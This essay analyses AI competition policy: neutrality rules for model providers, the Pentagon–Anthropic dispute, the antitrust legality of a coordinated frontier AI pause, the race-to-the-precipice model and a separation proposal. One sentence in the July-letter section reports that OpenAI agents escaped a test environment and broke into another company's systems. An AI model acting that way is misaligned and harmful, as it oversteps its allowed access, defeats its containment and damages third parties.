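Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, takes the contrary view that competition among model developers is fierce, though he was not replying to the Accelerator. Shortly before his promotion, Discourse Magazine reported, he and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the commission's study of deals between cloud companies and AI developers, objecting that it implied the market was already anticompetitive. Ramzanali and Rajan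 cite the same study as evidence of harm because it found that a cloud company had prioritized a large AI partner's chip supply over a start-up's.

Menlo's own numbers partly support Ferguson. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and about a quarter two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a "serial monopoly", in which different companies take turns leading the market, can still ruin start-ups that depend on the current leader. Both sides could be right, since three companies can compete hard and each still be able to harm a particular customer. Windsurf could offer other models, but its users wanted Claude. That is a reasonable argument for protecting customers from sudden exclusion, but weaker evidence that model developers should be regulated as fully as railroads, which often had no rival on a route.

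### Three refusals

Windsurf is the easiest case for the rule, because Anthropic gave no safety reason. Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to join its main competitor is not in a similar situation to other customers, but Ramzanali and Rajan wrote the rule to prevent this kind of exclusion. Scarce capacity would not be a good defence either if Claude Code kept its own supply. The bill does not deal with the one safety complication, which is that a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers and so spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

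The draft rule is clearly meant to let a model company refuse a customer whose questions look like preparation for a cyberattack, even if nobody has proved a crime, but its wording does not quite do so. It lets providers turn away companies controlled by foreign adversaries and those on government lists of sanctions or security risks, and it protects compliance with other laws. But the clause on malicious activity and security incidents contains a drafting mistake. Read literally, it says that nothing in the rule *requires* a provider to protect against such activity, when it was presumably meant to say that nothing *prevents* it. Changing a few words would fix this, but until then the provider would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable.

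Anthropic's Mythos is a harder case. In April 2026 the company gave this model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Most of the companies left out had done nothing suspicious. Every exception in the bill concerns the customer or another legal duty, but here the danger came from the model itself. Since the rule covers the availability of model versions, an excluded security company could complain that its competitors had received a powerful tool.

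Anthropic could reply that a company maintaining software used by millions is not in a similar situation to a small firm Anthropic knows little about. The distinction is sensible, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first recipients, and all four had invested in Anthropic. They also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, which is a good reason to include them. A regulator would have trouble telling whether Anthropic chose them for their infrastructure or their investments.

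The rule could also perversely discourage developers from sharing a dangerous model with defenders. It governs how a company treats its customers, so a developer that gave forty defenders access might face complaints, while one that offered the model to nobody would not. Congress could avoid this by expressly permitting a staged release for a limited time, with published criteria for who gets access.

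### Who would decide

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rule. They mention the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and a possible new digital regulator, supplemented by state attorneys general and private lawsuits. All of these would be better suited to judging prices and contracts than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The obvious remedy, which the Accelerator has not proposed, is to have a technical body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine the safety claim in confidence and advise the regulator.

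Telephone law offers some help in detecting a pretext. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the source of the proposal's central phrase, a customer who shows that a carrier treated similar services differently has made the first part of a case, and the carrier must then justify the difference. A model company in the same position would have to produce its evidence. The regulator could check whether the refusal followed the company's published policy, whether other customers who posed the same risk kept their access, and whether the company's own product still did what the company had called dangerous. A safety concern that first appears three weeks after a customer agrees to join a competitor also deserves suspicion.

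These checks would work well on a case like Windsurf and less well on one like Mythos, where a company might have both a real safety reason and a commercial motive. They also take time. Requiring a provider to keep serving the customer during the investigation could be dangerous if the safety concern is justified, but letting it cut the customer off immediately could cause a start-up to fail before anyone rules in its favour. The most workable compromise may be to allow immediate refusal on safety grounds, followed by a fast review and heavy penalties for bad faith.

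### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Accelerator had warned in 2024 that a government with too few suppliers is exposed to their politics. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court.

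The dispute supports the warning about dependence. The president allowed the Pentagon up to six months to phase Claude out, which suggests the military could not easily do without it. But Sitaraman and Pascal's main example, Elon Musk and Starlink, involved a private citizen intervening in a war, whereas Anthropic was defending limits it regarded as safeguards. Many people who want AI regulated would want a supplier to keep those limits.

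A neutrality rule would probably not have settled the matter, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, which equal treatment would not have required. A public option would have changed more, because a government with its own capable model would not have needed permission from Anthropic or any other outside company. Limits on the government's use of AI would then have had to come from the privacy rules and oversight that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted for public AI, instead of from Anthropic's contract terms.

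The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day and said it contained similar limits. Competition among suppliers protected the buyer, as the Accelerator would expect, but it also meant Anthropic could lose the work without any say in what its replacement allowed. A customer would find it harder to avoid limits that every developer kept, though competitors who agree on limits may violate antitrust law.

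## The dispute over an agreed slowdown, June to December 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause frontier AI development worldwide. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it was the first leading developer to do so. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, so many people who worry about frontier models want the rivals to act together. Such coordination draws scrutiny under competition law, because rivals who agree to produce less usually do so at their customers' expense.

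### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the companies cannot defend it by explaining why they made it. Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se, and a promise by several developers to stop building their next models looks very much like one.

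In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, a court may find it illegal per se. They could instead hire the same auditor separately to run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

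A pause needs firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties to work, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

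Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared methods and pooled computing power, none of which has to limit what anyone sells. Felstead worries that companies avoid even these. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this choice, though that is a guess. Both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

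Felstead proposes that Congress extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. The act already guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead also suggests copying the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

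Without action by Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The Justice Department could also use a "business review" letter to tell companies what it thinks of a particular plan before they carry it out. Guidance would be quicker than a statute but would offer less protection, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies.

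### Do more developers mean more danger?

The case for cooperation assumes that competition makes developers careless. Felstead cites *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

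If skill is random, spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, then each of *n* teams does best by choosing a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or full safety if that number is above 1. When *e* = 1, teams dislike a rival's success as much as a disaster. If *μ* is also 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, the safety level falls to 1/4 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. This happens because a team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, and each new rival makes winning less likely, while reducing safety still gives the same advantage.

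In the model, a smaller field is not always safer. Halving the hostility in the four-team case brings the risk back down to 50 per cent. If each team knows its own skill and hostility is very low, extra teams can even reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more skilled and can take more care and still win. But if two fully hostile teams can see each other's skill, the average risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The model is therefore an argument for cooperation that makes rivals less hostile, but against letting them know exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

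The model also assumes one race with one prize, in which no regulator, court or customer punishes a careless team. It doesn't count the harm that a few companies could do by acting together. Developers allowed to discuss their pace could also use the meetings to divide up customers, or to write a safety standard that they pass and a newcomer fails. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or for profit. Narechania and Sitaraman proposed regulation in 2023 because of the same worry about concentrated private power, and a broad exemption would remove one of the few existing checks on that power.

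### From the July letter to the November plan

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

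Amodei went further on September 12, when he published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Amodei thought the government did not have to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

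An antitrust exemption already had some support in Congress. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill while it was under negotiation (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

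Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which Felstead took as a hopeful sign. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The two requests can be consistent, since a developer could want binding rules and, until Congress passes them, legal protection for talks. But a company that got the exemption first would have less reason to keep pressing for the rules.

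On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly through the public exchange of September 12, to slow down, and that slower progress would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The four companies had not commented by the next day.

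The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to delaying a product, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, as they did in the July statement. Altman's remark that the companies need not wait is more useful to the plaintiffs, although it can also mean that each company should start on its own. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that companies can be sued even over a public exchange about slowing down.

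In October the Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to protect their position from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. In September Amodei had requested only a waiver for conversations, which would give the companies far less room to exclude newcomers than one that also covered what they agreed to do.

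Antimonopoly writers were hostile too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership. Hanley has worked at the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group separate from the Accelerator.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most of the replies in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One contributor pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. A third doubted that the agencies could lawfully balance safety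 against competition at all, given the engineers' case. The Chamber chose the contributors and published their replies without names, so the replies are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

That month Amodei also published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which relied on legislation instead of an agreement. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

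### A 90-day wait, by agreement and by law

Suppose four American developers sign a contract under which any of them that finishes a much stronger model must wait 90 days before using it to help build its successor. That is a long delay in this industry. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, has found that the length of the software tasks those systems can complete doubles about every four months.

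Subscribers could sue all four companies, and the signed contract would prove the agreement. They would argue that the agreement limits output by delaying the successor for every customer. If the court applied the per se rule, the companies could not present their safety evidence and would owe three times the customers' loss. Under the rule of reason, they could reply that the wait is short, gives them time for testing, and restricts only how they use the model internally. They could still sell the model on March 1 and compete on price. This is a better defence than the engineers had, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

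The contract would also be fragile. If one developer broke it, the others could hardly ask a court to enforce a promise that might be illegal. Nor would the contract bind a fifth developer. An exemption would protect the four from antitrust lawsuits, but any of them could still refuse to join or later leave.

A statute would make each developer wait regardless of what the others did. Felstead writes that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law could also cover the fifth developer and give officials the right to check how each company was using its computers. It would protect only the wait it required, so the Sherman Act would still apply if the four privately agreed to wait 120 days or to take turns releasing their models.

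The statute is the better choice on every legal point, but Congress would have to pass it, and in June Felstead saw no sign that this would happen soon. Someone would also have to define "much stronger" and decide when a model qualified. Established developers could lobby for a definition that suited them, so the accusation of capture has some merit even if the plan was proposed sincerely. Neither a contract among American companies nor an American law would bind developers in China.

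### What the Accelerator's tools would change

None of the main participants in the dispute addressed the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and its list of AI papers, as of September 2026, contained nothing on the exemption or on a coordinated slowdown. That month, in the *Nashville Post* article *Q&A*, Akers interviewed Ramzanali about what slower AI development could mean for the economy, the industry and ordinary citizens. The Accelerator's earlier work is easier to reconcile with a statute than with an exemption. In that work, the Accelerator prefers rules set in advance to lawsuits and accepts a small number of large companies only if the government supervises them.

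If more developers mean more danger, the public option is the Accelerator's riskiest tool, because the government laboratory that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted would train frontier models and so add a competitor. Without shareholders, the laboratory might be more willing to wait, but a president worried about China could also push it harder than any investor would. Vertical separation need not add a developer, because it keeps each model-building team intact.

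In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) describes what a strict separation would look like. He wrote it in March to give Congress a set of reforms for a possible crash. The largest data-centre companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had earned about $17 billion in 2025. That comparison is already out of date, because Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

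Ramzanali bases his proposal on the Glass-Steagall legislation of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking and split J. P. Morgan in two. It would forbid any company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, to own data centres, chip businesses or power generation. Google and Microsoft would have to give up their cloud businesses, as under his 2025 cloud bill. OpenAI would have to leave its data-centre ventures. SpaceX would have to undo its merger with Musk's company xAI or give up its planned data centres in space. Ramzanali would let the same company develop both models and applications for now, because those markets are still changing too fast to divide.

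The stricter separation rule goes further than the cloud bill, which let a developer keep data centres for its own use. Every large training run would have to use another company's machines, so outside providers could see how much computing each developer used. That would make a 90-day wait easier to verify. Ramzanali argues for separation on financial rather than safety grounds, but easier verification may be its greatest value to a safety regulator.

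Separation could also slow frontier AI development without an agreement between rivals. Ramzanali argues that independent chip and cloud companies would have much less reason to subsidise AI developers, who would have to raise more money from outside investors. Less money would probably mean smaller training runs. But new investors might want quick returns, and a developer that has lost a wealthy parent company may feel more pressure to release a model before finishing its tests.

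The other main proposal is a public cloud made from bankrupt data centres. Governments could buy them at a steep discount, and institutions such as the Energy Department's national laboratories could run them. The discount would partly answer doubts that government can afford to compete in AI. The public cloud would add a frontier developer only if someone used it to train a frontier model. It could also give independent researchers the computing power to test private models, if its operators vetted customers as carefully as a private cloud should.

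A crash would probably hurt safety work inside the companies. Ramzanali expects them to fire staff and cut research that brings no quick profit. He is writing about layoffs in general, but safety teams would be an obvious target. The public research he wants to protect is mainly in fields such as medicine, energy and weather forecasting, so Congress would have to add protection for AI safety research.

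Ramzanali's proposed "Digital Works Progress Administration", named after the New Deal jobs programme, could help the government hire the people it needs for oversight by matching unemployed software developers and other digital workers with public agencies. Lockwood had doubted that government could attract such people, but they would be easier to recruit after mass layoffs. They would also need an agency with authority over frontier models. Ramzanali's proposed digital regulator would deal with privacy, competition and transparency, so Congress would have to widen the regulator's remit or give the testing of dangerous models to another body.
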